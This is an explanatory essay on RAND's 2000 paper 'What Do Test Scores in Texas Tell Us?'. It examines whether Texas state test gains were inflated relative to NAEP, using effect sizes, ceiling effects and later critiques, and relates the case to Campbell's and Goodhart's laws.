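# RAND's "What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?" (2000) as a case of Campbell's law

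## What was the Texas testing system, and how can a test score become inflated?

In October 2000, four researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published a short paper called *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000). It compared the large gains that Texas students had made on the state's own test in the 1990s with the state's results on a national test. The gains on the state test were several times larger. The paper came out two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas, George W. Bush, was running on his record on schools. It also bears on Campbell's law, the claim that using a number to make decisions corrupts the number and distorts the activity it measures.

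### The state test

The Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, or TAAS, replaced an older test of minimum skills in 1990 and was fully in place by 1994. Students took reading and math tests in grades 3 through 8 and in grade 10. The House Research Organization's *The TAAS Test* (1998), a briefing for the Texas House of Representatives, also lists writing tests in grades 4, 8 and 10, and science and social studies tests in grade 8. Most questions were multiple choice, but the writing test included an essay. To pass, a student had to reach a fixed standard that didn't depend on other students' scores, so in principle everyone could pass.

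Teachers gave the test to their own students, and the state scored the answers. After each round the state released the questions and used a new set the next year, but Klein and colleagues point out that the new questions were very similar to the old ones in format and content. Texas changed the test slowly because officials wanted to compare scores from year to year. This also meant that anyone who had the old tests had a good idea of what would be on the next one.

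On the spring 1997 tests, third graders had to find the missing number in the series 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, blank, 26. Seventh graders read about a store display with 8 lights in the first row, 11 in the second, 14 in the third and 17 in the fourth, and had to work out how many lights the seventh row would have. Both questions require students to find a number in a pattern that increases by a fixed amount. They show how easily a teacher could recognize a type of question and drill it, but because they come from different grades, they aren't evidence that questions were repeated from year to year.

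### The stakes

The tenth-grade test had the highest stakes for students, who in most cases had to pass it to get a high school diploma. According to the House Research Organization, they could take it up to seven times before the normal graduation date and keep trying afterwards. Special education students could graduate under individual plans instead, and from the 1998–99 school year other students could substitute a set of end-of-course exams. The Texas Education Agency's *1999-2000 State Performance Report* reported that 91.6 percent of the class of 2000 eventually passed.

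Schools were under pressure too, because the state rated each one Exemplary, Recognized, Acceptable or Low-Performing. *When Does Accountability Work?* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016), which followed Texas students into adulthood and found both gains and harm from the ratings, describes how the state set them. It calculated separate pass rates in reading, writing and math for white, African American, Hispanic and economically disadvantaged students, counting each group that made up at least 10 percent of the school. The lowest of these pass rates determined the school's rating. Dropout and attendance rates also counted, but low math scores were nearly always what kept a school from a higher rating.

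The pass rates that schools needed rose over time. The Texas Education Agency's *Accountability Indicators and Standards 1994 to 2002* gives these thresholds:

| Year | Acceptable | Recognized | Exemplary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| 1995 | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| 1996 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 1997 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| 1998 | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 1999 | 45% | 80% | 90% |
| 2000 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

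In a hypothetical school, 85 percent of all students pass every test, but only 38 percent of economically disadvantaged students pass math. These results would meet the 1997 standard for an Acceptable rating. In 1998, the same results would fall below the new, higher standard and put the school at risk of a Low-Performing rating, although the state had a separate provision for schools that were improving. The quickest way to avoid that rating would be to get a few more economically disadvantaged students to pass math.

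People could lose their jobs over a bad rating. The state's education commissioner could send in an intervention team, replace a school's administration or close the school. The law also allowed officials to use ratings as the main factor in judging school administrators. Local newspapers often printed the ratings across a full page. The rewards were smaller. In 1997–98 the state divided $2.5 million among 2,668 schools with the top two ratings, an average of less than $1,000 each. Exemplary schools were also exempt from most state regulations.

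### The "Texas miracle"

Deming and colleagues report that the share of students passing the tenth-grade math test rose from 57 percent to 78 percent between 1994 and 2000. The state's own figures show a steeper rise, from 58.4 percent in the Texas Education Agency's *1993-94 State Performance Report* to 86.8 percent in spring 2000. The two series count different students. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, the journal version of the study by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, groups students by the year they first entered ninth grade, whereas the state reported on the tenth graders who took the test each spring.

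People called this the "Texas miracle" because of the overall rise and because Black and Hispanic students seemed to be catching up with white students. In the state's figures for tenth-grade math, the pass rate for African American students rose from 34.6 to 75.0 percent while the rate for white students rose from 71.9 to 93.2 percent, so the gap shrank from 37 percentage points to 18. The number of Exemplary schools grew from 67 in 1994 to 1,042 in 1998, while the 90 percent threshold stayed the same.

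In 1998, two years before the RAND paper, the House Research Organization was already reporting complaints that students were simply learning how to pass the test. Supporters answered that Texas students ought to master every objective on the TAAS anyway, and that tricks for multiple-choice questions would not help a student who could not do the math. Practicing for a test can teach real skills, so test preparation alone doesn't show whether the gains were real.

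### How a score becomes inflated

Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect a gain in the wider skill the test is meant to measure. It can happen without cheating, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a subject consists of 100 skills, and the test always covers the same 20. A student knows 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 on the test, so her score of 50 percent matches how much of the subject she knows. Her teacher, who has looked through some old tests, then teaches her six more of the tested skills. She now knows 16 of the 20, and her score rises to 80 percent, but she knows only 56 percent of the subject. Her score has gone up by 30 points and her knowledge by 6, so the other 24 points are inflation.

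The student learned six useful skills, and 80 percent correctly describes how she does on the 20 skills tested, but it is no longer a good guide to how she does on the other 80 skills. If the teacher had picked the six new skills at random from everything the student didn't know, about one of them would have been on the test, and her score would have risen to roughly 56 percent, in line with what she had learned.

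Real tests don't divide so neatly into skills, and a student can also learn habits that work only for one style of question. Klein and colleagues mention the wording and graphics of the TAAS, which changed little from year to year. They also cite reports from Texas teachers who spent especially large amounts of class time on test preparation.

Schools can also raise their results in cruder ways, by leaving out weak students or by fraud. In 2000, by the Texas Education Agency's count, 7.1 percent of students in the tested grades had special education exemptions. Many of those exemptions may have been proper, but each one removed a student from the pass rate. The state carried out more than 200 investigations into test irregularities in 1997–98, and it lowered the ratings of three Austin elementary schools after someone allegedly altered the identification numbers on low-scoring tests. Defenders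 of the TAAS replied that such cases were rare among the large number of students taking it.

### NAEP as an audit test

In the invented example, the student would score about 56 percent on a second test drawn from all 100 skills, which would show that the first score was inflated. Researchers use a second, low-stakes test of the same skills, called an audit test, to check gains on the first. Because the stakes are low, schools are unlikely to teach to the audit test.

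The RAND researchers used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students nationwide. Most states, including Texas, also arranged larger samples of their own to get reliable state results. NAEP produced no scores for individual students or schools and had no consequences for them. Trained outsiders gave the test instead of the students' own teachers, although in the state samples the outsiders could be local school district staff.

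NAEP's content was also broad. A national panel had agreed on what students should know, and the test included short-answer and essay questions along with multiple choice. Each student answered only some of the questions for that grade, and different students got different questions, so NAEP could cover far more of a subject than would fit into one sitting.

NAEP had some drawbacks as an audit of the TAAS. It tested only a few grades, and not every subject every time, so it couldn't be used to track Texas scores year by year. Students might also not try very hard on a test that didn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that any lack of effort should be about the same each time, which would lower the scores without distorting the gains. That seems reasonable if effort did stay constant. A harder problem is that NAEP followed a national framework, while the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum.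 In the example, this would mean that the two tests drew on somewhat different lists of 100 skills.

### Putting two tests on one scale

A gain of five points on one test can mean something quite different from five points on another. To compare them, the RAND researchers used effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

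effect size = (later average − earlier average) ÷ standard deviation

A 4-point rise in the average score is an effect size of 0.4 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.1 on a test with a standard deviation of 40. Effect size can also measure the difference between two groups in a single year. For scale, Klein and colleagues cite a gap of 0.8 to 1.2 between white and black students across a variety of large tests, and an effect of about 0.25 on third-grade reading from small classes in Tennessee.

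Effect sizes also avoid a problem with pass rates, which is that the difference between two groups' pass rates can shrink even when the difference between their average scores stays the same. In an invented example, two groups' scores follow the usual bell curve, with one group's average half a standard deviation above the passing mark and the other's half a standard deviation below. About 69 percent of the first group pass and 31 percent of the second. If every student improves by one standard deviation, the pass rates rise to 93 and 69 percent, and the difference between them falls from 38 points to 24. The shrinking difference in Texas pass rates was therefore weak evidence on its own that black students were catching up.

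### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell raised this concern long before the TAAS existed, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper that began as a 1974 conference talk in Hungary. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

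School tests were one of Campbell's examples. He thought achievement tests could be a useful guide as long as teachers taught in the ordinary way, aiming at broad ability. But once "test scores become the goal of the teaching process", he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort education. He described an experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's score improved. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to questions from the final test.

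Campbell spoke of two laws. The first is that the indicator becomes corrupted, so the score no longer measures what it used to. The second is that the process becomes distorted, so the teaching itself gets worse. The score of the student who learned six tested skills overstates her progress, which is the first kind of damage. If ordinary lessons would have taught her ten skills from across the subject, she has also missed out on four, which is the second kind. If they would have taught her only three, her score would be just as inflated, but she would be better off. An audit test can detect the inflation in both cases, but it can't distinguish between them, because that requires knowing what she would have learned without the pressure of the test.

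Goodhart's law, which is closely related to Campbell's law, comes from economics. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Hennessy, 2023, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which built on a similar phrase by Keith Hoskin.

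The familiar version of Goodhart's law is stronger than the original, which describes only a tendency. For Texas, the regularity is the link between a student's TAAS score and her wider ability in reading or math. The score is a proxy, standing in for an ability that is harder to measure, and Goodhart's law is about whether it remains a good proxy under pressure. Only Campbell's second claim covers whether the pressure also made Texas schools worse at teaching.

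## What did the RAND researchers compare, and what did they find?

In spring 1997, RAND researchers gave extra tests to fifth graders in 20 Texas schools as part of a larger study of teaching practices. According to *Candidates Spar Over Test Gains in Texas* (Viadero, 2000), a news report on the political row over the paper, its authors became interested in the TAAS in spring 2000 while looking through the results. Schools with high average TAAS scores did no better than other schools on the extra tests, which is very unusual.

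Twenty schools from one part of Texas couldn't establish anything about the state as a whole, so Klein and colleagues turned to published statewide results from the TAAS and NAEP. Most of their paper is about those results.

### The statewide gains

The researchers compared the reading and math scores of fourth graders in one year with those of fourth graders four years later. These were different children, so a gain means the later group did better than the earlier group had done in the same grade. The researchers made the same comparison for eighth-grade math, but NAEP's schedule ruled it out for eighth-grade reading.

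They also compared Texas's NAEP gains with the nation's, because a rise in Texas could be part of a national rise. The table gives the results as effect sizes where the paper's text states them, with ranges covering the racial groups.

| | Texas gain on NAEP | Compared with the nation's NAEP gain | Texas gain on TAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading | 0.13 to 0.15 (1994–1998) | About the same | 0.31 to 0.49 (1994–1998) |
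| Fourth-grade math | 0.25 to 0.43 (1992–1996) | Much larger | Much larger than on NAEP (1994–1998) |
| Eighth-grade math | Small (1992–1996) | Only slightly larger | Much larger than on NAEP (1994–1998) |

In fourth-grade reading, white students gained 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and 0.31 on the TAAS. Black and Hispanic students gained 0.15 on NAEP and up to 0.49 on the TAAS. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 moves the average student to about the 56th percentile of the earlier group, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th. Klein and colleagues call the TAAS gains "several times larger", which somewhat overstates the difference for white students, whose TAAS gain was about 2.4 times their NAEP gain.

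Texas's NAEP gains in reading were also nothing special. Only white students in Texas improved more than their counterparts nationally, by 0.08.

Fourth-grade math was the exception. Texas students made large gains on NAEP, well above the national gains, and white students pulled ahead of the nation the most. A gain of 0.25 to 0.43 is at least as big as the effect of small classes in Tennessee, which the researchers use as a reference point. If preparing for the TAAS had taught students only tricks for that test, it would be hard to explain why they also did so much better on NAEP. Still, their TAAS gains were much larger.

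The math comparisons have a problem, disclosed in a note: the two tests cover different years. The NAEP figures run from 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures from 1994 to 1998, so they overlap for only two years. According to Viadero, the researchers started in 1994 because the state's tougher testing program began then, but half of the NAEP math period came before that. If math teaching in Texas improved quickly after 1996, the TAAS figures would include the improvement and the NAEP figures would not. The reading comparison doesn't have this problem, because both tests cover 1994 to 1998.

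A later study, Linton and Kester's *Exploring the Achievement Gap Between White and Minority Students in Texas* (2003), compared eighth-grade math scores on the two tests in the same years, 1996 and 2000. In their table, the TAAS gains were 0.67 for white students, 0.89 for Hispanic students and 0.92 for African American students. (Their text gives a lower range, 0.47 to 0.65, which is still large.) On NAEP's 500-point scale, white and African American students each gained 3 points, which was not statistically significant, while Hispanic students gained a significant 10 points. The mismatch of years therefore doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement in eighth-grade math, though Hispanic students' scores did rise on both tests.

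### Following students from fourth to eighth grade

Klein and colleagues also compared fourth graders' NAEP scores with eighth graders' scores four years later, to see whether a state stood out in how much its students learned between the two grades. Comparing fourth graders from different years shows only whether fourth-grade scores rose.

The method works because NAEP put both grades on a single scale. Coley (2003), in *Growth in School Revisited*, explains that few of the same students would take the test both times, but each sample represents the same group as it moves through school. The comparison is imperfect because families move between states, and schools may exclude more students from the test in one year than another. The researchers couldn't make this comparison with the TAAS because it had no common scale across grades.

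| Subject and years | Group | Texas scores, 4th and 8th grade | Texas gain | U.S. gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1992–1996 | White | 229, 285 | 56 | 54 |
| | Black | 199, 249 | 50 | 50 |
| | Hispanic | 209, 256 | 47 | 49 |
| Reading, 1994–1998 | White | 227, 273 | 46 | 47 |
| | Black | 191, 245 | 54 | 55 |
| | Hispanic | 198, 252 | 54 | 55 |

The gains in Texas and the nation never differ by more than 2 points. Coley mentions a rule of thumb that one NAEP point equals about a month of school. By that rule, white students in Texas gained perhaps two months more than white students nationally over four years of math, while Hispanic students in Texas gained about two months less than Hispanic students nationally.

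Texas students in every group started out ahead. Black fourth graders in Texas, for example, scored 199 in math, compared with 192 for black fourth graders nationally. They kept that lead through eighth grade but didn't extend it. The lead therefore came mostly from what Texas did well by fourth grade, or from differences between Texas families and others.

States barely differ on this measure, so an average result is weaker evidence against Texas than it may look. Camilli (2000), in *Texas Gains on NAEP*, ranked Texas 17th among 35 states and two other jurisdictions for growth in math from 1992 to 1996, with a gain of 52 points for all students. Nebraska ranked first with 57, but its lead over Texas wasn't statistically significant. The comparison rules out a Texas miracle in the middle grades, but a state doing moderately better than others would have been hard to detect.

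The fourth graders of 1996, whose math scores had risen so much, reached eighth grade in 2000. According to Linton and Kester's figures, white and black eighth graders in Texas scored only 3 points higher that year than in 1996. Coley also found that Texas was among the states with the least growth in math between fourth grade in 1996 and eighth grade in 2000. Much of the improvement in fourth grade seems to have faded by eighth grade, at least for white and black students.

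### The gaps between racial groups

The two tests' results differed most on whether black and Hispanic students were catching up. In 1998, white fourth graders in Texas averaged one standard deviation higher than black fourth graders on NAEP reading. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average black student scored below about 84 percent of white students. Klein and colleagues report that this gap had widened slightly over four years.

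The black-white gap started out smaller on the TAAS than on NAEP and then shrank substantially. By 1998 it was about half as large as the gap on NAEP. The gap between white and Hispanic students also narrowed considerably on the TAAS, but it widened slightly on NAEP.

The evidence that the NAEP gaps widened is weak. In fourth-grade reading, students of color gained 0.15 and white students 0.13, which would narrow the gap slightly. For fourth-grade math, the paper describes the black-white gap as growing in one passage and as constant in another. The text gives no margins of error for these changes. It is safer to conclude that the NAEP gaps did not shrink, which is still very different from the TAAS results.

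Linton and Kester's later figures for eighth-grade math support that interpretation for black students. In Texas, the gap between white and black students on NAEP was 36 points in both 1996 and 2000. The gap between white and Hispanic students fell from 29 points to 22 in Texas but stayed at 31 nationally, so Texas had made some real progress with Hispanic students by 2000.

The TAAS gaps may have shrunk partly because the test was too easy for strong students. Suppose one student gets 34 of 40 questions right and another gets 26. Both then learn enough to answer 10 more questions of the same kind. The weaker student's score rises to 36. The stronger student would score 44, but the maximum is 40. The difference falls from 8 questions to 4, although they learned the same amount. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. It narrows the gap between two groups when more students in the higher-scoring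 group reach the maximum score.

Klein and colleagues found some evidence of a ceiling on the TAAS in their 20 schools. About two-thirds of the students there were in the subsidized lunch program for low-income families, yet 9 percent of students got 95 percent of the TAAS math questions right, and 7 percent did so in reading. Only a few students did this well on any of the extra tests.

Linton and Kester found a much stronger effect statewide. In 2000, 60.4 percent of white eighth graders had math scores in the top tenth of the TAAS score range, up from 34.2 percent in 1996. The figures for 2000 were 35.4 percent for Hispanic students and 26.9 percent for African American students. Linton and Kester concluded that the TAAS couldn't show whether the gap had narrowed.

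The RAND researchers' figures also show that the black-white gap on the TAAS fell from 12.2 points to 7.0, a drop of more than 40 percent. Measured in standard deviations, the gap fell only from 0.92 to 0.82, because scores had bunched together near the top and made the standard deviation smaller too.

A ceiling on TAAS scores can help explain the shrinking gaps, but not why scores rose more on TAAS than on NAEP. Students who reach the top of the scale can't show further improvement, so without a ceiling, the TAAS gains and their difference from the NAEP gains would have been even larger.

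### The odd results in 20 schools

In the study that first made the researchers suspicious, about 2,000 fifth graders took the TAAS in reading and math. A few weeks later, the researchers gave them three more tests. Two came from the Stanford 9, a commercial test series. One of these was a multiple-choice science test, and the other was a math test on which students wrote their own answers. RAND had developed the third, a science test in which students carried out experiments and answered questions about them in a notebook.

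The researchers then calculated correlations between test scores, first for individual students and then for the average scores of the 20 schools. Correlations run from −1 to +1. A correlation near +1 means those who score high on one test also score high on the other, and a correlation near zero means the scores have no straight-line relationship. Correlations are normally higher for schools, because averaging over many students cancels out much of the luck in individual scores.

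| Correlation between | Students | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford science and Stanford math | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS math and Stanford math | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS reading and Stanford science | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| TAAS math and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Poverty and Stanford math | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Poverty and TAAS math | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Poverty here means being in the subsidized lunch program or, for schools, the percentage of students in it.

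As expected, the correlation between the two Stanford tests was higher for schools than for students. But the correlation between TAAS math and Stanford math fell from 0.46 for students to almost nothing for schools. The state was rating schools, yet among these 20, a school's average TAAS score was no guide to its average on another math test, even though a student's TAAS score was a reasonable guide to how she would do on it.

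The two tests also differed in how scores related to poverty. Schools with more poor students did much worse on the Stanford math test, as researchers nearly always find. That pattern did not appear on TAAS math, where the schools with the fewest poor students and the schools with the most both had higher averages than the schools in between. This may be because the poorest schools drilled their students hardest for the TAAS. Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers in low-performing Texas schools reported more test preparation than teachers elsewhere.

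TAAS math scores correlated much more strongly with TAAS reading scores than with Stanford math scores. Format could be part of the reason, since both TAAS tests were multiple choice and the Stanford math test wasn't. But the Stanford science test was also multiple choice, and its correlation with TAAS math was only 0.48 among students. Something else the two TAAS tests had in common, possibly the preparation for them, must have mattered as well.

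These results are weak evidence on their own. Even if the 20 schools had been a random sample, a correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. They weren't a random sample, and *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?* (Toenjes, 2005) found the usual negative correlation between poverty and TAAS math scores, −0.55, across 2,825 Texas schools. The RAND researchers had written that they were "reluctant to draw conclusions" from the 20 schools. Their reply to Toenjes, *Response to "What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores"* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2005), added that the schools had "merely triggered and supplemented" the statewide analysis.

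### What the authors concluded

Klein and colleagues accepted that Texas students had become better at reading and math since 1994. They wrote that the size of the improvement depended almost entirely on whether one relied on NAEP or the TAAS. They concluded that this difference raised "serious questions" about the validity of the TAAS gains, but they didn't estimate how much of the gains was inflation.

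The researchers' preferred explanation was that many schools, perhaps especially those with many poor and minority students, were spending a great deal of class time on narrow preparation for the TAAS. In the body of the paper, they call this only "one plausible explanation", just after writing, "We do not know the sources of these differences." But the abstract of the version in *Education Policy Analysis Archives*, an online journal, states as fact that many schools were preparing students this way, although the study hadn't measured how any school used its time.

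The researchers also acknowledged that finding the causes would take "an extensive independent study", which they hadn't done. They hadn't compared the content of the two tests in detail either. In response to the possibility that the tests simply covered different material, they asked how different reading and math could be in Texas from the rest of the country. That is a fair question given how large a gap they found, but it doesn't replace a comparison of the test questions.

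The RAND researchers thought even the NAEP gains might be too high. They cited the researcher Walt Haney's evidence that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from NAEP while the nation was excluding fewer. More Texas students were also dropping out or repeating a grade, which can raise a grade's average score without anyone learning more.

The one other outside test available was the Metropolitan Achievement Tests, a national series that the state had given to a sample of Texas students. They scored slightly above the national average in most subjects, but Klein and colleagues gave this little weight because each school had chosen which classes would take the test. The state also hadn't published the sample's TAAS scores, so nobody could check whether these students were typical.

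The paper came out in a RAND series that gave authors "substantial latitude to express provocative views", although RAND did have it formally reviewed. Its recommendations were moderate. The authors supported large-scale testing and warned against using a single state test for high-stakes decisions about students, teachers and schools. They suggested that states:

- use one set of tests for decisions about students and another for decisions about teachers and schools, with outsiders giving the second set to samples of students
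- replace paper tests with computer tests that adjust to each student's level and draw on thousands of questions
- check gains regularly with audit tests
- study how high-stakes tests change what schools teach, and whether the effects differ between groups of students

A large bank of questions would make it harder to drill students on a few familiar types, and a test that adjusts its difficulty to each student would reduce the ceiling effect. Audit tests wouldn't prevent score inflation, but they would let a state find it before giving rewards and penalties based on gains that might not be real.

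## Did the paper show that Texas scores were inflated?

In fourth-grade reading, 58 percent of the TAAS gain for white students and up to 69 percent of the gain for black and Hispanic students did not carry over to NAEP. All of that would be inflation if NAEP measured everything that Texas children had learned, but it probably didn't. Critics of the paper have offered more innocent explanations for the difference, the best of which can account for the fourth-grade results but not the eighth-grade ones.

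### The row before the election

RAND told both presidential campaigns about the paper on October 23, 2000, and published it the next day. On October 25 the Democratic candidate, Vice President Al Gore, said in Nashville that the Texas gains were "illusory". Viadero reports that his party began running a television advertisement in battleground states about the study.

Klein's comments helped the Democrats. "I think 'the Texas miracle' is a myth," he said, as quoted in CBS News' *Texas Education*. He didn't go that far in his paper, where he accepted that Texas students had improved in both subjects.

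Karen Hughes, Bush's chief spokeswoman, called the timing "highly suspect". Education World's *RAND Report Questions Texas Test Gains* reported that the Bush campaign accused Klein of political motives and that Jim Nelson, the state's education commissioner, called the paper "shoddy research". The New York Times opinion article *The Real Improvement in Texas Schools* (2000) called the study "flawed and misleading".

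Stecher, who co-wrote the paper, said that as far as he knew nobody had a political motive. RAND's president, James Thomson, said that RAND published its work as soon as research, review and revision were complete, and did not hurry or delay it for political reasons. The timing does not affect the numbers, which came from published state and federal results. The testing program that the paper criticized began before Bush took office in 1995.

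Margaret LaMontagne, Bush's education adviser, complained more specifically that Klein had used figures from the Texas Education Agency's website instead of asking the agency for its complete data. This hardly matters for the main comparison, because NAEP gave no scores for individual students or schools that the researchers could have matched to detailed TAAS records.

### RAND against RAND

Nelson also cited another RAND study against the paper. In July 2000 a team led by David Grissmer had published a long report on why NAEP scores differed so much between states, and it put Texas near the top. The Bush campaign had been citing that report as independent proof of progress in Texas. The two studies differ in most respects:

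| | Klein paper | Grissmer report |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does NAEP confirm the gains on the TAAS? | Why do some states do better than others on NAEP? |
| Tests | TAAS and NAEP, plus extra tests in 20 schools | Seven NAEP tests |
| Years | 1992 to 1998 | 1990 to 1996 |
| Family background | No adjustment, but separate results for racial groups | Adjusted for differences between states |
| Result for Texas | NAEP gains well above the nation's only in fourth-grade math | Among the largest NAEP gains of any state |

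Grissmer's and Klein's findings can both be right. Suppose a state gains 0.2 standard deviations on NAEP while most states gain 0.1, and gains 0.5 on its own test. Grissmer's method would rank that state highly, and Klein's would show that 0.3 standard deviations of the gain on the state test were missing from NAEP. Nelson therefore used evidence that Texas did well on NAEP to defend its gains on the TAAS, which Grissmer hadn't examined.

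The two teams disagreed somewhat about how good the NAEP gains were. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a critique of both studies, calls this the "point of clearest conflict." The Klein paper describes the reading gains as unremarkable, and it includes the 1998 reading results, which came out too late for Grissmer to use. But Grissmer used seven tests, so his result depends less on luck in any one of them.

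Grissmer also adjusted for family background, estimating how states would compare if their students came from similar families. Separate results for racial groups partly account for family background, but they miss differences in income within each group. Grissmer's adjustment probably matters more for comparing Texas with other states in a single year than for measuring its gain over four years, since the families in a state usually change slowly.

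Klein and colleagues later wrote that the studies "do not in fact produce conflicting findings". That is true of the TAAS, but it overstates how well the studies agree on Texas's NAEP standing. Anyone who read only the Grissmer report would expect larger reading gains than Klein's team found.

### Did the TAAS simply test what Texas taught?

In Education World, Debbie Graves Ratcliffe of the Texas Education Agency argued that the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum, so it was unsurprising if lessons matched the test. She admitted that some schools did too much drilling. Grissmer also thought it "premature" to suggest that the TAAS results were invalid. He said state tests measure what schools teach in particular grades and were never meant to measure wider knowledge. Education Next also described it as unsurprising that scores rose faster on a test that followed the state's curriculum than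 on a more general one.

This is a serious objection, because Klein's team hadn't compared the content of the two tests. The economist Brian Jacob later did so in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007). He first compared trends on state tests with trends on NAEP and found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems. He then used data on individual TAAS and NAEP questions to look for the reasons in Texas.

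Results for individual questions can show where students improved, which an average doesn't show. If Texas students improved on the NAEP questions that resembled TAAS questions but not on the others, differences between the tests would explain the smaller NAEP gain. If they barely improved even on the similar questions, something else must have raised their TAAS scores.

Jacob found that some obvious differences between the tests couldn't explain why TAAS scores rose faster than NAEP scores. NAEP has questions that require written answers, for example, and lets students use calculators, rulers or protractors on some multiple-choice questions. Differences in the skills tested and in format did explain the extra TAAS gain among fourth graders, but not the trends among eighth graders.

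The fourth-grade result partly supports Ratcliffe and Grissmer, but it doesn't rule out inflation, because teaching only the tested skills is one way to inflate a score. The student in the earlier example learned six of the tested skills. In a question-by-question comparison, content would explain the entire difference between her two scores, but her score would still overstate her progress by 24 points.

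Whether the scores were inflated depends on why schools taught those particular skills. If Texas had decided that they were the most important things for a fourth grader to learn, the TAAS was a fair measure of what the state wanted and NAEP was a poor check on it. But if teachers chose them because they often appeared on old tests, students probably missed other parts of the state's curriculum. A better audit would have used a new test, written from that curriculum by people who had never seen the TAAS.

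What people take the scores to mean also matters. Nelson had said that Texas was closing the gap in *achievement* between minority students and others, a much broader claim than that minority students were catching up on the skills the TAAS tested. If some of the improvement depended on the format of the questions, it is even harder to defend as achievement, because a student who can solve a problem only when it looks familiar hasn't learned much math.

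Among eighth graders, the unexplained difference makes inflation more likely, though Jacob's result doesn't identify the cause. Schools may, for example, have persuaded eighth graders to try harder on the TAAS each year while their effort on NAEP stayed the same. TAAS scores would then rise even if students knew no more than before.

### What the 20 schools can support

Critics criticized the weakest part of the paper, the extra tests in 20 schools. Toenjes concluded that his statewide correlation of −0.55 between poverty and TAAS math scores "supports the validity of the TAAS test".

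The same correlation was 0.13 in the 20 schools. If they had been a random sample, the 95 percent interval around that figure would run from about −0.33 to 0.54, and Toenjes's statewide figure lies well outside it. A random sample of 20 schools would produce a correlation that far from the statewide figure only about once in 500 times, so these schools were almost certainly unusual, as Klein's team had warned they might be.

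However, the same schools' scores on the Stanford math test had a correlation of −0.72 with poverty. The corresponding interval, −0.88 to −0.41, doesn't overlap the one for the TAAS. An odd selection of schools can explain why the TAAS result differed from the statewide pattern, but it can't so easily explain why two math tests, taken a few weeks apart by the same children, had such different correlations with poverty.

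Klein and colleagues made a similar point in their reply. They wrote that they had wanted to know whether the two tests worked the same way in these schools, and had never tried to estimate the effect of poverty across Texas. They thought the difference was too large for content to explain. But without a comparison of the questions, that is only a judgment, and the two tests also differed in format.

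Toenjes's correlation is also weak evidence about inflation. If every school in Texas had raised its average by 10 points through drilling alone, poorer schools would still have scored lower than richer ones, and the correlation with poverty would have been exactly the same. The correlation can show that the TAAS ranked schools in a believable order in 1997, but not whether the rise in scores since 1994 was real.

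Toenjes acknowledged that broader comparisons between the TAAS and other tests would be needed to find out whether the mismatch in the 20 schools existed elsewhere. He couldn't check this himself, because he had only TAAS scores for the 2,825 schools. The case for inflation rests on the statewide results, which don't depend on the data from the 20 schools.

### How much could be chance?

NAEP tests only a sample of students, so its averages would differ slightly if it had picked other schools. The Klein paper doesn't report standard errors, the usual measure of this uncertainty, but a recent study gives a sense of their size. Using results from 2009 to 2024, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimate in *Two Watches* that the typical error in a state's change between two NAEP tests is about 0.045 standard deviations. The error comes from drawing two separate samples, so it should be about the same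 whether the tests are two years apart or four.

That is the error for all students in a state. Smaller groups have larger errors because fewer of their members take the test. If white students made up half of the Texas sample and a minority group made up a quarter, which is a rough assumption for the 1990s, their errors would be about 0.06 and 0.09. The margins below are about twice the errors, which gives 95 percent intervals. They ignore the uncertainty in TAAS averages, which is much smaller.

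| Finding | Estimate | Rough margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White reading gain, TAAS minus NAEP | 0.18 | ±0.12 | Yes |
| Black or Hispanic reading gain, TAAS minus NAEP | Up to 0.34 | ±0.18 | Yes, at the upper figure |
| Fourth-grade math gain on NAEP | 0.25 to 0.43 | ±0.12 to ±0.18 | Yes |
| White reading gain on NAEP, Texas minus nation | 0.08 | At least ±0.12 | No |
| Change in the black-white reading gap on NAEP | About 0.02 | ±0.22 | No |
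| Black-white reading gap in 1998, NAEP minus TAAS | About 0.5 | ±0.15 | Yes |

The paper's main finding holds up. TAAS reading scores rose more than NAEP scores did, and the difference is too large to be sampling error. The large gain in fourth-grade math also holds up, which is evidence against calling the whole Texas miracle a myth.

The data don't support the claim that racial gaps were widening. Klein and colleagues describe the NAEP gap as "increasing slightly" in the abstract of the journal version, and CBS News repeated the claim in the middle of the campaign. Samples of this size are far too small to detect a change of a few hundredths. The NAEP gap in reading might have grown or shrunk by 0.2.

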